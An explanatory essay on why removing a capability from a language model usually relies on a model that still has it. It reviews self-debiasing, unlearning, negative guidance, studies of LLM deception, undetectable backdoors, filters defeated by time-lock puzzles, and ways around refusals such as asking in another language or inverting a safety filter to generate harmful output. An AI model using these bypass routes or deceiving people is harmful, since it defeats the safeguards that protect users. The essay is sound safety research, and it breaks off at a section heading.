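# Why removing a capability from an AI model usually requires a model that still has it

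## What it means to have, hide or remove a capability

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text. Their developers often want a model to lack a particular ability, such as writing abusive text or explaining how to make a weapon. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and a good number rely on a model that has the ability. Whether that reliance is avoidable depends partly on what it means for a model to have an ability.

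An early example is the method in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021), which was meant to make language models produce fewer insults, threats and slurs without retraining them. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The method computes these probabilities twice, first from the user's text alone and then with a sentence added in front saying that what follows contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. The added sentence makes insults more likely, so the method penalises any word whose probability rises because of it, lowering that word's probability in the text the user will see. If "idiot" has a 2 percent chance of coming next in the ordinary text and a 20 percent chance after the added sentence, the method penalises it, but not "table", which the sentence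 doesn't make more likely.

So the developer has the model compute the insult in order to avoid it. Schick and colleagues treat the model's ability to recognise the unwanted content as a necessary condition, and they tested for it by asking models whether passages contained a threat, profanity or four other kinds of offensive language. The smallest model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any of the six. A model from the same family with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 72.7 percent accuracy, and the best model from a second family reached 87.3 percent. The method changes nothing inside the model, which can still write insults as well as it could before.

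### Inside a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The model's weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in the function. There are often billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the function computes while processing an input, so they change with the input.

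Training sets the weights, usually in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including much that its developers would rather leave out. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage that uses selected examples or ratings of the model's answers. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

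### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it normally does it. A propensity is how likely the model is to do it in ordinary use. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI also suggests looking at propensities.

The two behave differently in measurement. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in psychological testing, in which more capability never hurts. If θ is a system's level of capability and b is the difficulty of a task, the probability of success is

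P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a sets how steeply the curve rises. Success is a coin toss when θ equals b and becomes nearly certain as θ grows. A propensity can spoil performance from either side, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower and an upper limit and multiply two such curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper. The result is a hill. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50 percent chance and $500 with a 1 percent chance. The second option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first, and both get the item wrong even if they can do the arithmetic perfectly well. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did separately.

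A model may score low on questions about dangerous pathogens because it knows nothing about them, or because it knows a great deal but has a strong tendency to decline. The target capability is the capability that developers want a model not to have, or not to use. A test that only counts answers doesn't show developers whether the model lacks this capability or has it but doesn't use it.

### How much effort counts

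*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". The result depends heavily on that protocol, including the number of attempts it allows. If a model solves a problem with probability p on a single try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent in a hundred tries and 99 percent in five hundred. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the success rate on one try, from capability, and treats a question as within a model's range once p passes a small threshold, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent. Capability in this sense is more relevant than accuracy when somebody needs only one working set of harmful instructions and can recognise it on sight.

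The form of a question can also affect whether a model shows a capability. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to a model that has just finished pretraining and cannot reply in the format a test requires. The probabilities it assigns to the right and wrong answers may still show the competence the test was meant to measure.

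In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that a model has a capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A model counts as trying to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, so the definition does not assume that models have intentions. Their behavioural test is whether the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when the input changes in ways that do not. If a model is adding when it answers 57 to 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question should not. If the user had first told it to output 57 whatever the question, the same correct answer would be no evidence of addition. The full definition requires only that trying reliably leads to success under some set of background conditions, such as a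 particular way of prompting the model and sampling its output.

This account fits ordinary safety training well. Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning a model on human ratings makes it much less likely to try to write hate speech, but does little to change whether it would succeed if it tried. They admit that the account has trouble with fine-tuning so effective that no prompt could get the model to try. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest a repair borrowed from the philosophy of human action: the model must also have some other action practically available to it which, if tried, would typically amount to doing X.

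For safety purposes, it is simpler to ask how much effort it takes to draw an ability out of a model. Harding and Sharadin come close to this. On their account, fine-tuning produces a new model, so what the fine-tuned version can do is not strictly a fact about the original. But they add that if very little fine-tuning brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it, and that the computing budget needed might serve as a measure of how hard the ability is to draw out. Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, so it makes sense to count fine-tuning as one more kind of effort. A capability is then what a model can do given a stated amount of prompting, examples or further training. Under this definition, "the model cannot do X" is incomplete unless it specifies that amount, since with enough training a large model can learn almost anything.

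### Suppression, removal and the retrained model

Suppressing a capability makes it unlikely to show but leaves whatever produces it in the model. Removing it changes the model so that relearning it takes about as much training as a model that never had it would need. Suppose a model that was never trained on a subject needs 10,000 training examples to reach a certain score. If a treated model needs only 50 to reach the same score, the treatment suppressed the capability, whereas if it needs 9,000, the treatment came close to removing it. Results can also fall anywhere between these.

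*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model has a capability for addition if it contains any circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Suppression leaves the circuit in place but makes it rarely affect the model's output.

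Unlearning, in its broad sense, means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Researchers usually define the goal using a forget set, which is data representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. The ideal result is the model that developers would have got by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. Because training involves chance, the formal definition compares probabilities. For any collection of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the collection must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody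 could tell the two procedures apart by their results.

A model that meets this standard may still have a dangerous ability, because the retrained model may have it too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has learned to classify shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still gets circles right, because many other circles remain in the data, but gets the star wrong, because few other stars do. The paper uses "untraining" for cancelling the effect of particular examples like these three. It keeps "unlearning" for the more ambitious aim of matching a model that never saw any circles or stars, when the developer can supply only a sample of them. If the forget set holds only examples that the model never memorised individually, perfect untraining leaves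 the model unchanged, while unlearning would require a large change.

Methods built for one aim can fail badly at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms designed for a complete list of the bad examples failed catastrophically when researchers had found only some of them. Lists of the data behind dangerous capabilities are nearly always incomplete too. A forget set of papers on pathogens leaves out the textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts that cover the same biology. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that their definition works only when an ability comes from a well-defined part of the data. A general skill such as detecting edges in images may come from nearly all of the data, which leaves no specific part to exclude when retraining.

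In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue for the opposite usage. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely listed forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They sort the other work called unlearning by intent: lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling the model's internal representations, overwriting facts, training refusals, and filtering or steering when the model is used. WMDP, a well-known benchmark, scores methods by how far they lower a model's accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Yoon and colleagues classify what it measures as capability suppression.

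Yoon and colleagues object more to the evidence offered for forgetting than to the terminology. Many benchmarks count any failure to answer as forgetting, so a model that refuses everything scores better than one retrained without the data, which might still give a partly correct answer. Refusing questions about the data also doesn't show that its influence has gone. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model could later decline every question in that collection and still keep the improved mathematical reasoning it gained from it. Because retraining a frontier model just for comparison may be impractical, Yoon and colleagues accept a stand-in, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the data was added, provided researchers disclose that they used one.

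Both papers are right about the confusion, but their proposals for the word are incompatible. The retrained reference makes most sense for its original use, when people ask companies to delete their personal data. Those requests concern particular records, so it does not matter if the model can infer similar things from other sources. That matters a great deal for weapons, so a better standard there is how hard it is to regain the capability, which does not depend on which documents taught the model. This standard still requires a comparison model that never had the capability, and such models are scarce.

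### Three awkward cases

A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Zulu still has the capability, because a user needs only a translation program to get the answer. Its developers have suppressed the capability for some inputs. A model that lacked the knowledge in English would look much the same from outside. One way to tell the two apart is to reword the English prompt, which can get round a refusal but can't supply missing knowledge. Yoon and colleagues list multilingual queries among the simple changes that are often enough to recover supposedly forgotten content.

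When a model regains a removed skill after a few examples, it may have kept the skill in a hidden form, as experiments on suppressed knowledge often find, or it may have learned the skill anew, since capable models can learn many new tasks from a few examples. Telling these apart requires giving the same examples to a model that never had the skill. If that model needs thousands of examples, the first model had kept some of the skill. If it also needs only a few, the removal was as complete as it can be, but it added very little safety because the skill is so easy to learn.

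A model that lacks a fact may still be able to look it up. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function and treat the software around it as part of the test conditions. On that view, a model with perfect content filters keeps its harmful ability even though the product built on it cannot show it. Web search is the reverse case, because the product supplies a fact that the model lacks. A developer who has removed the recipe for a toxin from the weights can truthfully say that the model does not know it, but the model may still be able to find the recipe, follow the chemistry and explain the difficult steps. It is hard to say what a forget set for those abilities would contain.

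## The argument that selective removal needs the capability

Writing a forget set means deciding which documents teach the target capability and which do not, and that takes some knowledge of the subject. A chemist can separate papers on nerve agents from papers on pesticides, although the two share much of their chemistry. Someone who knows no chemistry would struggle, and so would a program that only counts words. Every method that takes one ability out of a model and leaves the others meets the same difficulty, which suggests a general argument:

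1. To remove one capability and keep the rest, a developer needs a signal that tells the two apart.
2. Something has to supply that signal.
3. When the harm depends on what a text means, telling harmful from harmless takes much of the knowledge needed to produce the harmful kind.
4. The model itself is usually the best available holder of that knowledge.

A signal here is anything that distinguishes the target capability from everything else, such as a label on a training document, a classifier's score or a pattern in the model's activations. If all four premises hold, a developer who wants to remove a capability will usually have to work with a model that has it. But each premise has exceptions, some of them large.

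### Three strengths of dependence

The strongest version of the conclusion is that the model being changed must itself have the capability. The method of Schick and colleagues requires this, because the model must be able to predict an insult in order to penalise it. A weaker version requires only that some model has the capability, such as a large model that labels training documents for a smaller one. The weakest version requires no capable model, only examples of the harm or people who can recognise it.

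If the strongest version is true, nobody can make a model safe in this way without first making a dangerous one. If only some model needs the capability, one dangerous model, kept secure, could help make many others safe. If examples and experts are enough, a few chemists with a list of relevant texts could do the work. The first two premises establish at most this weakest version. The third adds that whatever supplies the signal must know the subject, and only the fourth requires that knowledge to be in a model.

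A detector that checks a model's answers needs its knowledge for as long as people use the model, but unlearning needs that knowledge only until training ends. If the training signal comes from the model being changed, it weakens as unlearning proceeds, because a model that has lost some of its knowledge of chemistry is worse at judging chemistry. The developer can avoid this by taking the signal from a frozen copy of the original model. A model could therefore supply the knowledge needed for its own unlearning and end up without it, though the frozen copy would still have it.

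### Removal without a signal, and signals without understanding

A developer can remove every dangerous capability from a model without any signal by replacing all of its weights with random numbers. This also removes every useful capability, which is why the first premise includes the words "and keep the rest". Training a smaller model is a less extreme version of this approach. Smaller models tend to lack the harder skills, so this doesn't help if the dangerous skill is easier than the useful ones.

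Another exception involves backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a malicious developer plants in a model and triggers with a secret input. Some backdoors can't be detected without breaking standard cryptography. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, 2024) show that a defender can sometimes remove these backdoors without detecting them, much as people wash germs off their hands without seeing them.

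Their simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers in wrap-around arithmetic, like hours on a clock, and gets a random 15 percent of all sums wrong. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels, so the answer should still be x + y, but the program has now worked on random sums, where it is usually right. All three steps are right about 61 percent of the time, so the most common answer over many repeats is almost certainly correct. The user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

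The procedure still uses a signal, but the signal describes the behaviour to keep. For addition, it relies on the known rule that splitting the numbers differently doesn't change their sum. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose right answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has a comparable rule for good advice about chemistry. Dangerous knowledge is also harder to remove this way than a backdoor. Restoring correct answers removes a backdoor, because a backdoor makes the model depart from them, but it wouldn't remove a working recipe for a toxin, because the recipe is itself a correct answer.

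The second premise is hard to deny, but something very simple can supply the signal. Suppose a model has memorised a password. A filter that blocks that exact string only has to match text. It doesn't even need to contain the password, because it can store a scrambled fingerprint of it and check each output against that. But a user who asks for the password backwards will get past the filter.

Lists of banned words have the same weakness on a larger scale. Schick and colleagues point out that a model can write abusive text entirely in words that are harmless on their own, and that banning words also keeps a model from learning about the subjects those words belong to. One widely used list included "tied up" and "make me some". Exact matching works when the harm lies in a particular string, but it fails in the cases the third premise covers, where many different strings carry the same harmful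 meaning.

### Permitted lists

A developer can also specify what a model is allowed to say instead of describing the harm to prevent. A bank could restrict its assistant to 200 answers that its staff have written and checked. The assistant would then never explain how to make a weapon, even if nobody at the bank had thought about weapons. This is safer than listing what is forbidden, because anything left off the list is blocked rather than allowed, but it makes the assistant much less useful.

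People ask a general assistant for things nobody foresaw, so its permitted list can't consist of finished answers. It has to describe kinds of answer, such as "chemistry that a student might need", and someone or something must decide whether each answer fits. When the permitted answers are close to harmful ones, this is the same decision that a forbidden list would require. A permitted list avoids the need for a model with the capability when the allowed answers are far from harmful, or when there are few enough for people with the relevant knowledge to check one by one.

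### From producing to recognising and back

Aristotle makes a similar claim to the third premise in the *Metaphysics* (Theta 2). He contrasts heat, which can only make things hot, with medicine, which can produce both health and disease. He argues that a capacity based on knowledge can produce both contraries because the same account explains a thing and its absence. For example, a doctor who knows what keeps a heart beating also knows what would stop it.

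Probability theory gives a more exact version. Let x be a piece of text and c the property of being harmful. Then p(x) is the probability that a model writes x in ordinary use, and p(x|c) is the probability that it writes x when it is producing harmful text. The share of all its text that is harmful is p(c), and p(c|x) is the probability that x in particular is harmful. Bayes' rule connects them in two directions:

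p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) p(c)

p(x|c) ∝ p(c|x) p(x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first line turns a producer into a recogniser, because if someone aiming at harm is much more likely to write a text than someone who isn't, the text is probably harmful. The second line turns a recogniser into a producer by letting an ordinary model write freely, scoring each text with the recogniser, and keeping the ones that score high.

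How well the second trick works depends on how often the ordinary model produces harmful output by accident. Suppose it does so once in 10,000 tries, and a detector built as a safety filter catches 90 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 10,000. In 10,000 tries, the detector flags on average 0.9 harmful outputs and about 1 harmless one. Someone could therefore use the filter to generate harmful material by keeping only what it flags. They would get one output per roughly 5,300 tries, and about 47 percent of those outputs would be harmful.

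Now suppose the model produces the harmful item once in a billion tries. The same detector flags about one output in 10,000, but only about one flagged output in 111,000 is harmful, and finding a harmful one takes more than a billion tries. In both cases the detector multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 9,000 (0.9 divided by 0.0001), which is enough if the odds start at one in 10,000 but almost useless if they start at one in a billion.

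*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an experiment in which chemists carried out a version of the first case. They used a system that designs drug molecules and normally marks a candidate down if it looks toxic. They reversed the scoring so that predicted toxicity counted in a candidate's favour, which was possible because the system already had a component for scoring toxicity, included for safety. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the system generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents. Nobody synthesised or tested the new ones, so the experiment shows how easily the system could be redirected, but not how poisonous the molecules would be.

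A checker is far more useful to a weak model when it can judge unfinished work. If the model gets each step of a nine-step task right one time in ten, it completes the whole task once in a billion tries. A checker that sees only finished attempts would therefore need about a billion of them to find a correct one. A checker that judges each step as it comes would need about ten tries per step, or 90 altogether. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee of this kind for chains of reasoning. It shows that a learned verifier can turn a weak generator into an accurate one, provided that the generator has a reasonable chance of continuing correctly from any correct beginning.

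So the third premise is truer of some recognisers than of others. A recogniser that identifies only finished products may give very little help in making them, while one that can detect whether a half-finished attempt is on the right track contains most of what a producer needs.

### Where the two abilities come apart

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but computer scientists widely believe that no fast method finds one in every network that has one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a language model with a billion parameters to tell correct cycles from incorrect ones. It reached 98 to 99 percent accuracy on networks it hadn't seen, depending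 on how they calculated its score. When asked to write down cycles itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its training data.

They also proved that this can happen in general, for a recogniser built out of a model's own writing probabilities. Such a recogniser scores an answer y to a question x by

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model afterwards and β is a fixed number. The score measures how much more likely the answer has become. To rank every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ, training need not make right answers more likely by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If that factor is 100 and the right answers started with a total probability of one in a trillion, they end at one in ten billion. The model then recognises right answers perfectly and will practically never write one. This agrees with Bayes'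 rule, since the detector is excellent but p(x) is tiny.

Routes through networks are a special case because the rule for checking them is short. Facts are closer to what developers worry about. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to state the fact ("What is the cure for this disease?") and to judge a proposed answer ("Is this the cure?"). The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to state the facts, so for a while a model could judge well above chance but state almost none of the facts.

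This counts only partly against the third premise. The models learned both abilities from the same sentences, so a model that could confirm a fact had already learned the dangerous material, only more weakly. Someone with a list of 50 candidate answers could also extract the fact from such a model by asking about each in turn. Still, the experiment shows that at one stage a model can check facts well enough to be useful but is poor at supplying them, though this gap usually closed with more training.

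When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the old facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them as true declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When a fact was replaced with a new version, the models stated the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A developer who tested only with open questions would have concluded that the old fact was gone.

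The gap between models' ability to judge answers and their ability to produce them seems to widen as models improve. *UQ* (2025) had models answer hard exam questions and then judge one another's answers without seeing the solutions. From weaker to stronger models, the ability to judge grew faster than the ability to answer.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) provides evidence in the other direction. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human volunteers on 13 sets of language tasks, each in two forms, writing an answer and choosing one from several options. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways.

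The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can be better at judging than at stating and still judge worse than people do. *The Generative AI Paradox* compared models with people, and found them weaker at choosing than a person who writes equally well would be. Davidson and colleagues compared a model's judging with its own stating. The older result also comes from models that are now several generations old. Still, the 19 percent is a reason for caution about the fourth premise, because the hardest decisions about harm involve subtly different texts, and a model that writes such texts fluently may not be able to sort them.

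Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, compare a generator, which sees examples from an unknown collection and must eventually produce only new members of it, with a predictor, which must learn to tell whether any given item belongs. They prove that for some families of collections only generation is possible, and for others only prediction. Intuitively, the first case arises because a generator can keep to the part of the collection it is sure about, while a predictor has to get the whole boundary right. An attacker who wants one working set of instructions is in the generator's position, and a developer who wants to block all of them is in the predictor's. The first line of Bayes' rule works only with a producer that assigns sensible probabilities to every harmful text, which requires much more than being able to write a few.

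Developers therefore cannot assume that a model's ability to generate answers agrees with its ability to validate them, and some try to make the two agree. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats one model as a generator under one prompt and a validator under another. It calls the model consistent when the generator gives some probability to every answer the validator accepts and none to the rest. Training models towards this standard would be unnecessary if they already met it.

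*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the false statements that models produce to errors in a yes-or-no classification task. If a pretrained model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, it will produce some of the incorrect ones. The same reasoning plausibly applies to harmful content. A model that writes freely about chemistry but reliably avoids weapons must have some way of telling the two apart, even if it never states the difference.

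### Deception as the hard case

Deception fits the third premise better than most harms, because the words alone don't determine whether a statement is a lie. "The shop closes at five" is honest from someone who believes it, even if it is false, and deceitful from someone who knows that the shop is open until eight and wants the customer to stay away. No list of banned phrases could catch the lie, so a recogniser has to work out what the speaker believes and what the speaker wants the listener to believe. The liar has to keep track of the same things.

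Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) states that an agent must understand that others can hold false beliefs in order to plant one on purpose. It describes experiments by Hagendorff (2024) in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room, while an older model, GPT-3, failed at even simple deceptions. Work on detecting deception draws on the same ability. *AVCORP* (2026), a dataset for training lie detectors, combines a classification of deceptive tactics with nested reasoning about what one party thinks another believes. Such data would probably also be good for teaching a model to lie.

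If lying and spotting lies rest on shared knowledge, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, tested this with 75 people in groups of five. Participants took turns giving true or false opinions on subjects such as animal testing, while the other four judged whether the speaker was lying. Overall, the judgments were right 51.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. But people who judged better also told lies that were harder to detect. The correlation between skill at judging and the detectability of a person's own lies was −0.47, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. This finding repeats an earlier result from the same laboratory, although two older studies, in which liars and judges did not interact, found no link.

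For language models, Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, built a small version of the party game Mafia that scores the abilities separately. One player, the mafioso, has secretly killed someone. A detective knows who did it, and a villager knows nothing and has to decide whom to believe. The probability p that the mafioso escapes follows a simple formula,

ln [p / (1 − p)] = v × (m − d),

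where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at getting the truth across and v the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them. If v is zero, the villager might as well toss a coin.

Ten models played 14,000 games. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the four most successful liars, but as the villager it voted correctly only 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.7 percent for Grok 3 Mini. It was an exception, since models that were better at lying also tended to be better at detecting lies. In Costa and Vicente's published win counts, the correlation between the two is about 0.63 across the ten models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. General ability may explain some of it, since the three smallest models did badly in both roles.

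*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) also found models weak at detecting deception, with 52 percent accuracy in a similar eight-player game. Its figures deserve little weight, however, because the abstract reports that the werewolves, the liars in this game, deceived in 31 percent of turns, while the results list 56 deceptive statements out of 74, or 76 percent.

Together, these studies support the moderate claim that deceiving and detecting deception both rely on an understanding of other minds, but each also takes its own skills. A model can therefore be good at deceiving and poor at detecting deception. Removing the shared understanding to stop deception would be a poor choice in any case, because the model could then not warn a user about a scam. Developers want a model that understands deception but does not practise it, which requires changing its propensity to deceive.

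Even here, the signal can sometimes come without a person or model judging who is lying. In the Mafia game, the rules determine this, so every statement has a reliable label. Costa and Vicente suggest using these labels to develop lie detectors. Outside such games, there is rarely a record of what a speaker believed.

### Whether the model itself is the best judge

The fourth premise is about what happens to be available. Schick and colleagues had models judge offensive text partly because there weren't large enough sets of labelled examples for many kinds of bias. The models had already learned the distinctions in pretraining, so they could apply them given only a short description of the unwanted content. Using that knowledge takes almost no effort, whereas building a new dataset takes months of human work.

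Yet GPT-2 had written all the test sentences, and the best judge of them was T5, a larger model from a different family. This supports the weaker version of the conclusion, that some model must have the capability, but not necessarily the model being changed. The correct answers came from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier from outside both families. So a separate classifier for this kind of harm already existed, though it was imperfect, with scores that had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings on a small sample.

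*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt outside judges. It considers a filter that inspects a user's prompts before they reach the model, but has less computing time than the model and cannot see the model's weights. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method that seals a message quickly but takes a set amount of computation to open, and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and the filter does not, so no filter of this kind can distinguish the disguised prompts from innocent ones. Giving the filter as much power as the model would remove this disadvantage, but the developer would then have to guarantee that a second powerful system behaves well.

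A companion result concerns filters on the model's answers and holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The proofs show that there are models no such filter can make safe, though Ball and colleagues admit that these models are artificial constructions. This is weaker than their conclusion that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The proofs also don't show that a developer could get an honest judgment out of the model itself. They do suggest that it is risky to rely on a judge weaker than the system it judges, especially when that system is more capable than any human expert.

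Another defence of the fourth premise is that the model needs the knowledge to behave well. The blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* argues this for racist text. Developers could delete all such text from the training data, or they could leave it in so that the model learns what racism is, and then fine-tune the model to argue against racism. The post recommends the second option and compares it to teaching a child about racism and how to combat it instead of sheltering the child, though it calls the analogy very imperfect. It also predicts that deletion will work less and less well, because better models will be able to write a racist essay on request without having seen one like it.

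That prediction is more convincing for some harms than for others. Writing an essay that defends a repugnant thesis takes general skill at arguing and a hostile premise, which the user supplies. The details of making a pathogen more infectious don't follow from general skill in the same way, so a model that never read about them might not know them. Experiments with filtered training data can test this. For harms of that kind, the argument may require only biologists who can pick out the relevant papers.

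## Negative guidance: computing the unwanted output in order to avoid it

A model that has learned to write insults can use that knowledge to avoid them. Negative guidance methods compute what a model would produce if steered toward the unwanted output, then move the actual output away from it. The self-debiasing method of Schick and colleagues is one of the simplest, and its arithmetic shows where the method depends on the capability.

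Let p(w) be the probability that the next word is w given the user's text, and p_bad(w) the probability of the same word after the added sentence has announced rude language. The method takes the difference

Δ = p(w) − p_bad(w).

If Δ is zero or positive, the word keeps its probability. If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the probability by e^(λΔ), where λ is a strength the developer chooses, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose λ is 10 and a word's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the model is set up to predict rude text. Then Δ is −0.4, the multiplier is e^(−4), or about 0.018, and the word's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.0037. If no other word loses probability, rescaling raises this to about 0.005.

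The added sentence makes no difference to the predictions of a model that never learned what rude language is, so Δ is zero, the multiplier is one and the word's probability stays at 0.2. Such a model may well write the insult, because it can learn a word from its training text without connecting it to the description "rude". The method therefore needs a model that links insults to the words the developer uses to describe them. The smallest GPT-2 model, which could not recognise offensive text better than chance, probably lacked that link.

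Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on the largest GPT-2 model, using 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic text out of many models. Without it, an average of 39.4 percent of the model's continuations contained each of six kinds of offensive content. Self-debiasing lowered this to 28.8 percent with λ at 10 and to 17.6 percent with λ at 100. The stronger setting made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, although human raters found its writing slightly more fluent than before and about half as offensive.

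A second experiment tests the need for the capability more directly. Schick and colleagues measured how often three models preferred the more stereotyped of two similar sentences, where an unbiased model would score 50 percent. RoBERTa, which was trained on much more unfiltered web text than the two BERT models, started with the most bias, at 65.5 percent, and improved most, by 6.7 points compared with 3.7 and 3.3 for the BERT models. Schick and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa improved more because it was trained on more biased text and so recognised bias better, though three models are too few to settle this. RoBERTa also had more bias to remove, but that explains only part of the difference. Measured as a share of the distance from 50 percent, it lost 43 percent of its bias and the BERT models about 35 percent each.

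The method can also fail when the model has learned the unwanted content well. One prompt ended in the middle of a death threat, and the model repeated the threat word for word with and without self-debiasing, probably because the threat was almost certain to continue anyway. If a word's probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.97, Δ is −0.02, and with λ at 10 the word's final probability is 0.94.

### Subtracting a second model

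The knowledge can also sit in a separate model. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that human raters had marked as toxic, and another on 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked. They call the toxic copy the anti-expert and the other the expert. While the main model writes, both copies assign their own probabilities to the next word, and the method combines the three:

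P_new(w) ∝ P(w) × [P_expert(w) / P_anti(w)]^α.

With α at 2, the setting Liu and colleagues used, a word that the anti-expert gives four times the probability the expert does has its weight cut to a sixteenth, before rescaling. Because the formula uses a ratio, it also suppresses rare words, which self-debiasing mostly misses. If a word's probability rises tenfold from 0.001 to 0.01, self-debiasing with λ at 10 reduces its weight by only 9 percent. The same tenfold ratio between anti-expert and expert cuts the word's weight to a hundredth.

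Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 continue each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times. For 52 percent of the prompts, at least one continuation was toxic. Using both the expert and the anti-expert reduced this to 13 percent. They also tested the two halves of the method separately. The expert alone, the model trained on harmless comments, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46 percent of prompts, hardly better than the original. Subtracting the anti-expert, with the original model used in place of the expert, reduced the figure to 19 percent.

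In this experiment, subtracting what the model should avoid worked far better than writing with the expert, which had learned from good examples. The comparison slightly favors subtraction, because the researchers could tune its strength and had no such setting for the expert. Subtraction alone also made the text much less natural, but adding the expert reversed most of that effect.

DExperts does not require the main model to recognise toxicity. Liu and colleagues used their GPT-2 copies to steer a version of GPT-3 without access to its weights, by adjusting the probabilities of the 100 most likely words at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52 to 11 percent. This result supports only the weaker kind of dependence, in which some model must have the capability, but not necessarily the one being made safe.

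Training an anti-expert also takes little data and computation. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one processor were enough to match the best earlier method. But GPT-2 had already been trained on a great deal of web text, so the comments probably brought out an existing ability rather than adding a new one. A model never trained on abusive language would presumably have needed many more. The developer also has to build a toxic model and keep it available for as long as the main model is in use.

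### Steering pictures away from a description

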